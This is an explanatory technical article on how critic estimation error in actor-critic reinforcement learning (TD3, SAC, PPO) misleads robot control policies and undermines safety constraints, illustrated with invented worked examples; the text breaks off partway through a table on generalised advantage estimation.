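# Critic error in reinforcement learning for robot control: how it misleads the policy and how to guard against it

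## How an actor-critic robot controller learns and what counts as unsafe

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards. In robotics the program is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and engineers often train it in a physics simulator before copying it to the robot. Many controllers for walking robots and small drones come from actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor, or policy, maps the robot's observed state to an action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow. Each round of training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, so the accuracy of those ratings limits how good the finished controller can be.

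### States, actions and values

At each short time step, the controller receives a state s and outputs an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, used this setup to teach a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk. The state held the motor angles and the tilt and rotation of the body. It also held the five previous observations and actions, because hardware delays make a single reading misleading. Each action set the swing and extension of each leg. The reward grew with forward speed and shrank when the body accelerated abruptly or pitched too far.

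A controller that chased only the next reward would lunge forward and fall. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take in s. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. All three are defined for a particular policy, so when the actor changes, their true values change too, and even a previously accurate critic must learn the new ones.

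### One training cycle

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm that shows the four parts of the cycle in a simple form. First, the robot or its simulated copy acts. The program adds a little random noise to the actor's output so that the data also cover slightly different actions. Second, the program stores a record of s, a, r and s′ in a memory called a replay buffer.

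The third part updates the critic, and here there is a difficulty: nobody knows the true Q-value that the critic should output. The way round it is the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The program draws a random batch of stored records and computes a target for each:

y = r + γQ′(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state, and Q′ is the target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic. The update moves the critic's output for s and a closer to y. Learning from a target that contains the critic's own estimate is called bootstrapping. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the target network estimates the next value at 20, the target is 19. If the next value is really 10, the target should be 10, so an error of 10 in the next state's value becomes an error of 9 in the target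 for the current state. The target network is used to keep the target steady. In the experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, it moved only 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update.

The program updates the actor last. It computes the action gradient, which is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and adjusts the actor to output actions with higher estimates. The cycle then repeats, for a million steps in the TD3 benchmarks. Because the critic's estimates are never exact, adjusting the actor this way tends to lead it to actions whose value the critic overstates.

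### TD3, SAC and PPO

TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) has a deterministic actor, which always produces the same action for a given state. The program adds noise only while gathering data. TD3 is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored records produced by earlier versions of the actor. In the original experiments, the buffer held the whole history of the run. The actor uses only the action gradient from the critic. To guard against critic error, TD3 adds a second critic (the "twin") and updates the actor only once for every two critic updates (the "delayed").

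SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored data, but its actor outputs a probability distribution and draws the action at random from it. The objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to the entropy of the distribution times a weight called the temperature, which the 2018 version of the algorithm tunes automatically. The actor still follows the critic's action gradient. The program draws a random number and computes the action as a smooth function of the state and that number, so the gradient can pass back through the action into the actor. Because SAC reuses data, it needs few enough steps to train on hardware. The Minitaur robot learned to walk from about 160,000 steps, or roughly two hours of real time.

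*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses random actions, as SAC does, but is on-policy. In each round, several copies of the current policy gather new data, and the program makes a few passes over that batch before discarding it. The critic estimates only the state value V(s). Because the action is not one of its inputs, it provides no action gradient. PPO instead computes r + γV(s′) − V(s) at each step, which is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted, and combines these differences over the following steps into an estimate of the advantage. It makes the action more probable in that state if the estimate is positive and less probable if it is negative. The objective removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% in one round.

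*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that PPO has been the standard choice for transferring policies from simulation to real robots because it scales easily across many parallel simulators. The paper itself uses FastSAC and FastTD3, versions of the off-policy algorithms SAC and TD3 tuned for massively parallel simulation. *FastTD3* (2025) describes a controller for the Booster T1 humanoid and reports that PPO and FastTD3 produced notably different gaits from the same reward function. A humanoid controller today could have been trained with PPO, FastSAC or FastTD3.

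### Reward, cost and the cost limit

A controller that earns a high reward may still be unsafe. A self-driving car, for example, may earn a high reward by driving fast while its risk of collision climbs (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*). One remedy, which developers of legged robots have mostly used, is to subtract penalties from the reward. According to Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, this often requires ten or more reward terms, with coefficients that can take months to tune and may not carry over to another robot. A limit on a joint's angle or torque, by contrast, has a physical meaning, and an engineer can read it from the robot's specification.

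The constrained Markov decision process makes room for such limits. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) It adds a cost c at each step, separate from the reward, and a cost limit d. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π and C(π) for its expected discounted total cost:

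C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d. A second network, the cost critic, estimates the future cost of an action. It learns by the same bootstrapping as the reward critic, with the cost c in place of the reward r.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. If a problem has no tempting policies, the constraint doesn't matter, because ordinary reward maximisation already solves the problem. Most robot tasks have many tempting policies, since going faster usually earns more reward.

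The common way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the limit into a price. A Lagrange multiplier λ, never negative, weights the cost:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between updating the actor to raise L at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises if the estimated cost exceeds d and falls if the cost is below d. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute the popularity of this set-up to the fact that, if reward and cost share a discount factor, the actor's update is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward. This is because the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is then the weighted sum of their values.

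The two critics need different kinds of accuracy, however. A reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A correct ranking does not help set the multiplier λ, which depends on comparing the estimated cost with a fixed limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is just below it, so λ moves in the wrong direction.

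### A robot choosing its speed

In an example with invented numbers, a mobile robot near a person chooses a speed a between 0 and 1 m/s. Its true reward value is 10a, so faster is always better for the task. Its true expected cost is 20a², which grows with the square of speed, as kinetic energy does. The cost limit is 5. There is only one state, so each value includes everything that happens later.

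The limit requires 20a² ≤ 5, which makes 0.5 m/s the fastest permitted speed. It earns a reward of 5. Every higher speed is tempting in Xu and colleagues' sense, up to full speed, which earns 10 at a cost of 20. With a multiplier of 0.5 the combined objective is

10a − 0.5(20a² − 5) = 5 − 10(a − 0.5)²

and this peaks at exactly 0.5. The slopes agree. At that speed the reward rises by 10 for each extra metre per second and the cost by 20, and half of 20 cancels the 10.

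Training has to find the multiplier λ. For any λ of at least 0.25, the best speed is 1/(4λ). If λ starts at 0.25, the robot drives at 1 m/s and its cost is 20, which is 15 over the limit. If each update raises λ by a hundredth of the excess, the first update brings λ to 0.40, which lowers the speed to 0.625 m/s and the cost to about 7.8. The second brings λ to 0.43 and the speed to 0.58 m/s, and further updates gradually move both values towards 0.5. A multiplier of 1 would be too strict, with a speed of 0.25 m/s and a reward of 2.5.

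While its actions vary randomly, a SAC or PPO actor must keep its average speed slightly lower than a deterministic actor's. For example, a policy that picks 0.4 and 0.6 equally often has an average speed of 0.5, but its average cost is (3.2 + 7.2)/2 = 5.2, which exceeds the limit.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A robot that stands still three times out of four and drives at full speed the fourth time has an average cost of 20/4 = 5, which meets the limit. This policy is poor, with a reward of 2.5, but the constraint permits it because only the average cost is limited, not how the cost is spread. A person nearby when the robot drives at full speed faces a cost of 20.

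A stricter requirement applies at every step. Zhao and colleagues write it as c(s, a, s′) ≤ w for every transition the policy can produce, where w is the largest cost allowed in one step. In the speed example, requiring that 20a² never exceed 5 excludes the stop-and-sprint robot. A requirement of intermediate strictness limits probability. For instance, the robot must stay out of collision for a whole episode (one complete run of the task) with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small chosen δ.

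Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that limiting the expected total cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, though, the first limit implies the second. The survey by Wachi and colleagues gives the reason, which is that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding that number to 0.01 thus keeps the chance of a collision to 1% or less. This limit is overcautious in a rather arbitrary way, because it counts every step the robot stays unsafe. A policy with a 1% chance of getting stuck against a wall for 50 steps scores 0.5 and fails, although it meets the 1% requirement. Discounting has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.99, a collision 300 steps into the episode adds only 0.05 to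 the discounted cost, so a policy can meet a limit on the discounted sum despite late collisions unless the designer tightens the limit.

The type of limit should depend on how the harm occurs. A collision does its damage in one step, and safe episodes can't make up for it, so it needs a requirement that holds at every step, or at least a limit on its probability. The same is true of a robot arm that may release a glass only over a stable surface, another of Zhao and colleagues' examples. Wear and energy use accumulate, so a limit on the total or average suits them. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total consumption before it reaches a charging station must stay within its battery charge. Excess speed can usually be treated the same way, since a brief overshoot followed by slower driving often does no harm. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and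 colleagues, 2026) tests its robot controllers on velocity tasks that limit expected velocity. Near a person, however, excess speed should be treated like a collision, because injury depends on the speed at the moment of contact.

Kim and colleagues sorted more than ten safety limits for their legged robots into two kinds. Limits on body contact with the ground and on joint position, velocity and torque applied at every step. The limit on foot speed at contact applied to the average, because that speed cannot always be zero on slippery ground. In training, however, both kinds became limits on expected discounted cost. A per-step limit D became d = D/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, allowing one bad step in a hundred gives d = 1. For the every-step limits, D was small but not zero, because a policy with random actions can hardly meet a limit of zero. The optimiser was therefore given a limit on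 how often violations could occur.

This gap between the stated requirement and the trained one is common. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) begins with the requirement that a car avoid collisions at all times, but its method aims to satisfy the per-step constraints in expectation. Labels can also mislead. Li and colleagues call a task "hard-safety" when an unsafe event ends the episode, which discourages falls but does not prevent them. Their "soft-safety" navigation tasks allow an expected cost of 10 in an episode of at most 400 steps. Enforcing a rule at each step generally requires a separate component that checks actions while the robot runs.

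A safety limit may apply only to the finished policy, which Xu and colleagues call safe deployment, or to every intermediate policy as well, which they call safe exploration. Kim and colleagues could ignore safe exploration because they trained in simulation, where falls cause no damage. The Minitaur learned on the real machine, and too many falls would eventually have damaged it. Mestres and colleagues offer a partial guarantee for safe exploration, the harder case. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by no more than a margin that comes from sampling error and bias in the estimates. More episodes reduce the sampling error but not the bias. The researchers used the method with PPO-style estimates to train controllers for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone, though this version does not meet all the assumptions behind the guarantee.

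## How critic error changes the policy in TD3 and SAC

A critic can mislead the actor even when its errors average out to zero. Training favours actions with high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the action is good or because the error is positive. Positive errors are therefore more common among the actions training favours than among actions in general.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

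Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect in Q-learning, an older algorithm for tasks with a short list of possible actions. Q-learning has no actor. It builds its target from the highest estimate in the next state:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Suppose two actions are equally good, and the critic's errors for them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is too high by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56, because it is always the one with the more positive error.

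Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of the bias for errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. With n equally good actions, the target is too high by

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average, which for five actions is about two-thirds of ε. This is the worst case. The bias disappears if the best action leads by so much that its range of error does not overlap with the next one's. Thrun and Schwartz expected little bias in games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many small movements lead to places of similar merit. Motor commands resemble navigation in this respect, since a slightly different torque usually has almost the same value.

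Bootstrapping then passes the bias backwards, because the inflated value of one state enters the target for the state before it, where the maximum adds new bias. If each update added a bias of 0.56 at a discount of 0.99, the total bias B would settle where B = 0.99(B + 0.56), which is about 55. A robot that earns a reward of 1 per step has a true value of 100, so its critic would estimate about 155.

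That figure illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast, because a real critic's errors are neither independent nor centred on zero. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias* that even separate critics have related errors if they learn from the same replay buffer.

But large overestimates do occur. Thrun and Schwartz simulated a robot that used five possible movements to get past an obstacle to a goal. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, so no true value could exceed 1. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more. At a discount of 0.98, the highest they tried, learning failed completely even with the best of their six approximation methods. A high discount makes the task harder because the true values of neighboring states are closer together. At 0.98, being one step closer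 to the goal raises the true value by only 2%, so a small bias is enough to reverse the order of two states. TD3 learns successfully at 0.99, so 0.98 is not a general limit.

### How small errors accumulate

Maximisation is only one source of error in the targets. The network may also be too small to fit them all, or training may not have gone on long enough. Fujimoto and colleagues give an identity that covers every source. Let δ be the residual, the part of the gap between target and estimate that training has not closed:

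Q(s, a) = r + γE[Q(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a)

The same equation holds for Q(s′, a′), and for the state after that. Substituting each into the one before gives

Q(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

The critic's estimate is therefore the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of all future residuals. If the estimate is 0.1 above its target at every step, each residual δ is −0.1, and at a discount of 0.99 the estimate is 10 above the true value. An engineer who monitors only the training error would see an error of just 0.1. Residuals of mixed sign partly cancel, so the danger comes from residuals that mostly have the same sign over many steps, such as those caused by maximisation bias.

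The sum runs over the states that the current policy will visit, whether or not training has covered them well. Each critic update in the TD3 experiments used 100 records from the replay buffer. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such an update reduces the error on those records but doesn't guarantee that the error is small on the rest.

### Overestimation with a deterministic actor

Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the same bias appears in TD3, even though its actor takes a small step along the critic's slope and never computes a maximum over actions. They compare two short updates of the same actor, equal in length. One follows the critic and produces the policy π_c. The other is hypothetical because it follows the true Q-value, which is unknown, and it produces π_t. Q̂(π) is the critic's average estimate for the actions that policy π chooses, and Q(π) is the average true value of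 those actions. Both values assume that the robot returns to the old policy after the first action.

The argument has three premises:

1. Q̂(π_c) ≥ Q̂(π_t). The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, so for a short enough step, no other step of the same length raises the critic's estimate more.
2. Q(π_t) ≥ Q(π_c). For the same reason, the step along the true gradient raises the true value at least as much as the critic's step does.
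3. Q̂(π_t) ≥ Q(π_t). At the correctly updated policy, the critic does not underestimate on average.

Together, these inequalities give Q̂(π_c) ≥ Q̂(π_t) ≥ Q(π_t) ≥ Q(π_c), so the critic either overestimates the value of the policy it helped to produce or estimates it exactly.

The first two premises follow from the geometry of gradients, but the third is an assumption about the critic. If the two steps are not scaled to equal length, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that the critic is right on average for every policy on the first part of the path from the old actor towards the correct update. A critic whose estimates are too low on average violates the third premise. This can happen in TD3, because its targets use the lower of two critics' estimates. Saglam and colleagues argue that this remedy for overestimation can cause substantial underestimation.

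A weaker conclusion survives without the third premise. Adding the first two inequalities gives

Q̂(π_c) − Q(π_c) ≥ Q̂(π_t) − Q(π_t)

The actor drifts towards policies that the critic overestimates more or underestimates less, whatever the critic's average error. Measured as estimated value minus true value, the critic's error is at least as high for the policy the actor adopts as for the policy it would have adopted with a perfect critic. For example, the critic may underestimate the adopted policy by 4 and the perfect-critic policy by 5.

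The argument shows the direction of the bias but not its size, so Fujimoto and colleagues measured it. They trained DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the single-critic algorithm that TD3 builds on, to control two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. Over a million steps of training, they compared the critic's average estimate across 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

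In a second experiment on Hopper, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics with and without a slowly changing target network. With a fixed policy, the estimates fluctuated more without the target network but ended up behaving much the same. When the policy was also learning from the critic, the estimates without the slow target network diverged wildly. The critic's errors did the most damage when the actor could move towards them. The actor chooses an overrated action, the next targets include that action's inflated value, and the critic's new estimates push the actor further in the same direction.

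New data counteract this loop. The robot soon tries actions that the critic overrates, and the worse-than-predicted results go into the replay buffer. Underrated actions don't get this correction because the actor avoids them, but they also do less harm to the targets. How far an overestimate grows depends on whether new data arrive faster than the actor changes.

### The actor follows slopes

So far the errors have been errors of value. The actor in TD3, however, uses only the slope of the critic's estimate. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved the result behind the update. Let μ(s) be the actor's output and θ its weights. The gradient of the expected return J is

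∇J = E[∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a)], with the slope taken at a = μ(s)

The first factor is how the action changes with the actor's weights, and the second is how the value changes with the action. The formula averages their product over the states the policy visits. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, but Silver and colleagues showed that the formula needs no extra term for this. The formula is exact for the true Q, but they warn that with an approximate critic, the update may not point in a direction that increases the expected return.

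The robot that chooses its speed near a person shows how this can happen. With the multiplier at 0.5, its true combined objective was 5 − 10(a − 0.5)², which peaks at 0.5 m/s. Suppose the critic's estimate has a small ripple:

5 − 10(a − 0.5)² + 0.2 sin(20πa)

The value error is never more than 0.2, on a curve that ranges from 2.5 to 5, and it is exactly zero at a = 0.35. The true slope there is +3, so the robot should speed up. But the slope of the ripple is 4π cos(7π), or about −12.6, which makes the estimated slope −9.6, so the actor slows the robot down.

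If the actor's steps are small, it stops at about 0.33 m/s, at a false peak in the rippled curve where the critic's error is +0.19, close to its maximum. An actor that starts at 0.65 m/s also gets stuck, at about 0.62 m/s, if the multiplier stays at 0.5. The true cost there is 7.7, above the limit of 5. Each of the ripple's ten cycles has a false peak because the ripple's slope reaches 12.6, while the true slope is never steeper than 10 between 0 and 1 m/s. The ripple can come from either the reward critic or the cost critic, since at this multiplier a cost estimate that is 0.4 too low has the same effect as a reward estimate that is 0.2 too high.

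Checking the critic's values might not reveal the problem. The ripple is zero at every multiple of 0.05, so a test at the 21 speeds 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 would measure no error, although the critic's slope is wrong by 12.6 at every one of them. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) point out in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a function can fit any finite set of values exactly and still have arbitrary slopes at those points.

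If the critic is too high by 30 for every action in a state, its slope with respect to the action does not change, and neither does the actor's update in that state. The error can still do damage one step earlier, where the robot's action affects which state it reaches next. An action that leads to the overrated state gets a target that is too high by 30γ, which can give the critic the wrong slope in the earlier state.

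### How wrong the slopes are in practice

Ordinary critic training fits the critic's values to targets and has no term for their slope with respect to the action. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, illustrate the result with a task that has one state and actions between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. A critic trained with DDPG learned an irregular surface with noisy slopes. Even a perfect critic would have given the policy little guidance, because the immediate reward is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the edges of the band. Rewards given only for success, which are common in robotics, create the same difficulty.

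D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, measured slope error directly. They first proved that the error in the actor's update is at most

L/(1 − γ) × the average size of the slope error

where L bounds how strongly the action responds to the actor's weights. The value error does not appear in the bound. They then took a simulated pendulum, fixed a randomly initialised actor and trained only the critic. Because they could differentiate through the simulator, they knew the true slope at each step. The critic trained in the usual way "completely fails" to predict it, in their words.

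The same paper describes as surprising that algorithms with such critics still learn reasonably good policies. This is consistent with the bound, which gives the maximum error in an update; the actual error can be smaller. A likely reason is that the actor uses the same weights for all states, so slope errors in different directions partly cancel when the update averages over a batch. The pendulum test also used a random actor on a simple task, and slopes may be more or less accurate around a trained policy on a more complex robot. Still, the test shows that a critic can have a small training error and inaccurate slopes.

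### Critics whose slope errors cancel

Silver and colleagues had already found conditions under which slope errors cancel exactly. They call a critic compatible with the actor if it meets two requirements. First, its slope at the actor's chosen action must be a linear function of the critic's weights w, built from the actor's own sensitivities:

∇_a Q_w(s, a) = ∇_θ μ(s)ᵀ w

Second, w must minimise the mean squared error of the slope. At that minimum, the slope errors average to zero when weighted by ∇_θ μ(s), which measures how the action changes with the actor's weights. This weighted average is the error in the actor's update, so the update is correct even if the slopes in individual states are wrong.

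A compatible critic has just two terms. One is the value of the state, and the other changes linearly as the action moves away from the actor's choice. The linear term gives absurd values for large deviations, but the actor needs only the direction in which value rises near its chosen action. Silver and colleagues used such a critic to train a simulated octopus arm with 20 action variables to hit a target, and all ten runs reached a good solution.

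The second requirement is hard to meet because the true slopes are unknown. Silver and colleagues instead learned w by ordinary value training and accepted that this meets the requirement only approximately. The neural critics in TD3 and SAC do not meet the first requirement either. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that current algorithms contradict the theory they are based on. They are right that the theory's guarantee does not cover these algorithms, but the algorithms' good results on many benchmarks show that compatibility is not necessary for learning.

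D'Oro and Jaśkowski later tried to make the critic's slopes more accurate by training it on slopes as well as values. The slope depends on how an action changes the next state, so their method, MAGE, also has to learn a model of the robot's dynamics. Training on slopes alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the usual value error as a second term in the loss. Over the first 100,000 steps, with five runs of each method, MAGE learned at least as fast as the other methods on every benchmark, but it took about twice as long to train as a comparable method with a learned model.

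Saglam and Kalogerias avoid the critic's slope altogether. Their algorithm adds a small random change to the action, compares the critic's values with and without it, and infers a direction from the difference. If μ now stands for the size of the random change, the error in the update is at most a constant times

ε/μ + Gμ

where ε is the typical value error near the actor's action and G measures how quickly the true slope can change. A larger μ makes value errors matter less, because they are divided by a longer distance. It also blurs the true curve, which is the second term. In the ripple example ε is about 0.14 and G is 20. At μ = 0.05 the two terms are 2.8 and 1, while at 0.01 the first term alone is about 14.

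### What SAC's random actions change

SAC does something similar as a by-product of its random actions. In each state, its actor should maximise

E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the probability density of the action and α is the temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues write the action as a = f(ε; s), where ε is the random number that SAC draws and f is the smooth function that the actor's weights define. Differentiating through f gives the actor's update:

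∇J = E[(∇_a Q − α∇_a log π) · ∇_θ f − α∇_θ log π]

The critic enters only through ∇_a Q, as in TD3, but now at a randomly drawn action. (SAC takes this slope from the lower of its two critics' estimates, whereas TD3's actor always uses the first critic.)

The formula is easier to read for one action drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, so that a = m + σε. The log-probability is then −ε²/2 − log σ plus a constant, and the objective becomes E[Q(m + σε)] + α log σ plus a constant. Its two slopes are:

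- for the mean, E[Q′(m + σε)]
- for the standard deviation, E[ε Q′(m + σε)] + α/σ

The mean therefore follows the average slope over nearby actions instead of the slope at a single action. Averaging does not change the slope of the true curve in the speed example, because that curve is a parabola, but it multiplies the ripple by exp(−(20πσ)²/2).

| Standard deviation (m/s) | Share of ripple that remains | Average estimated slope at mean 0.35 |
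|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 100% | −9.6 |
| 0.01 | 82% | −7.3 |
| 0.02 | 45% | −2.7 |
| 0.03 | 17% | +0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | +2.9 |

With a standard deviation of 0.05, half the length of a ripple, the actor moves in the right direction at almost the right rate. With 0.01, it does hardly better than a deterministic actor. Silver and colleagues proved the general result that the gradient for a random policy approaches the deterministic gradient as the randomness shrinks to zero.

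Averaging removes only errors that are narrow compared with the spread of actions. If the ripple were 1 m/s long instead of 0.1 m/s, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s would leave 95% of it. A critic that overrates all high speeds therefore misleads SAC about as much as TD3.

Na and Lee use an identity by which the average slope equals E[Q(m + σε) ε]/σ, which depends on the critic's values but not on its slopes. A value error that never exceeds 0.2 can therefore change the average slope by at most 0.16/σ, however jagged the error is. For σ = 0.05, this limit is 3.2. The true slope at 0.35 m/s is 3, so the error could still cancel it if the critic were 0.2 too high at all speeds below 0.35 m/s and 0.2 too low at all speeds above it.

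The protection also depends on σ, which the critic influences. At a narrow peak, the slope is positive on the left and negative on the right, so E[ε Q′] is negative and pushes σ down. A false peak can therefore narrow the distribution until averaging no longer removes the peak. The automatic temperature does not prevent this in every state, because it keeps only the average randomness across states near its target. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best, but a sharp critic error has the same effect on the policy update as a clearly best action.

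TD3 smooths the critic's targets by adding random noise to the next action when it computes them, because Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that a deterministic policy can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. The noise pushes the critic toward similar values for similar actions. The actor still follows the critic's slope at a single action, so it benefits only to the extent that the critic becomes smoother. Na and Lee also smooth the targets, but their actor follows an averaged slope as well. Their version of DDPG remained competitive on standard benchmarks and did better on most of the variants with stepped rewards, where ordinary DDPG is more sensitive to irregular slopes.

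### Why this matters on a physical robot

In a simulated benchmark, a misled actor earns less reward and takes longer to train. On a real robot, the same error can cause harm, partly because critics are least reliable where data are scarce, and a competent robot has few records of near-accidents. If one record in 10,000 comes from a near-accident, only about 1 in 100 batches of 100 records contains one. Training then corrects the critic's estimates for ordinary walking thousands of times more often than its estimates for the instant before a fall.

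Sometimes the buffer has no relevant record. Suppose a robot has driven past people at full speed 500 times, and each pass carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. There is a 61% chance that it has never had a collision. If it hasn't, the data include the benefit of speed but no collisions, so the critic will overrate fast passes however well it fits the data, and the actor will make them more often.

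The value of an action can also change abruptly near an accident. For a legged robot that earns a reward of 1 per step, the value is about 100 while the robot can keep its balance and nearly 0 once a fall is unavoidable. A neural network tends to smooth this drop into a slope, so it overestimates some of the actions just past the point where a fall becomes unavoidable. If reward also rises towards that point, because faster or longer strides earn more, training can push the actor towards it.

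*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximising expected reward leaves a policy exposed to rare catastrophes even in principle, because an average can hide them. Critic error makes this worse because the estimated average may leave out the catastrophe.

New data eventually correct the critic's overestimate of an action, but only after the robot has tried it. On hardware, that attempt may break a leg joint or injure someone. The policy stops learning when training ends, so any error the actor has learned from the critic remains in the policy deployed on the robot.

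## How critic error changes the policy in PPO

PPO evaluates each action it tries by comparing the outcome with the critic's prediction, and critic error enters through that comparison. The critic gives the actor no action gradient to follow, so PPO avoids the false peaks that can trap a TD3 actor at the wrong speed.

### From sampled actions to an update

For each sampled action, let ρ be its probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. PPO adjusts the actor to raise

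E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)]

where Â is the estimated advantage and the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2. Each round starts at ρ = 1, where clipping has no effect and the gradient is the average of Â∇log π(a|s).

If the policy draws its action a from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, each sample pushes the mean by Â(a − m)/σ², where Â is the action's estimated advantage. Averaged over many samples, this gives the average slope of the advantage over nearby actions. Na and Lee use the same identity to smooth a critic, but PPO uses real outcomes in place of most of the critic's values. In the speed example, a PPO robot averaging 0.35 m/s would sometimes try 0.33 or 0.37, find that the faster speed did better, and speed up.

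### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually computes Â by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the residual, the target minus the estimate, on a single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is already an estimate of the advantage, but it contains only one real reward and relies on the critic for everything after it. A k-step estimate uses k real rewards before it turns to the critic:

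rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

GAE averages the estimates for every k, with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, and the average simplifies to

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the first residual, and when λ is 1, it is the actual return minus V(sₜ).

### How a value error reaches the advantage

Suppose the critic's estimate is the true value plus an error e(s). Each residual then changes by γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). In the GAE sum, the error of the next state appears twice, as γe(sₜ₊₁) from the first residual and −γλe(sₜ₊₁) from the second, which leaves γ(1 − λ)e(sₜ₊₁). The same partial cancellation happens at every later state, so the advantage shifts by

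−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

The first term is the same for every action in the current state. Because the action probabilities must add up to 1, pushing them all equally changes none of them, so the term drops out of the expected gradient. In a finite batch, the term cancels only approximately, and the error adds noise. The cancellation also requires actions sampled from the policy, so it can fail when a recovery controller takes over. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) treats this case.

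The second term biases the gradient if different actions lead to states with different errors. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the factor γ(1 − λ) is about 0.05, so an error of 10 in the next state alone shifts the advantage by about 0.5. If every later state has the same error, the shift is 10 × 0.0495/(1 − 0.9405), or about 8.3.

For example, a long stride may be worse than a short one by 5 but lead along a path where the critic overrates every state by 10. If the critic is right about the short stride's path, the long stride appears better by 3.3, and PPO makes it more common. If the critic instead overrated every state on both paths by 10, it would lower both advantages by 1.7, and the short stride would still appear better. A cost critic's errors pass through the same formula, but the dangerous ones make a risky path appear to have a low cost.

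A higher λ reduces this bias but adds noise. The last column below assumes a correct critic and equally noisy, uncorrelated residuals.

| λ | Shift from an error of 10 in the next state only | Shift from an error of 10 in all later states | Noise relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
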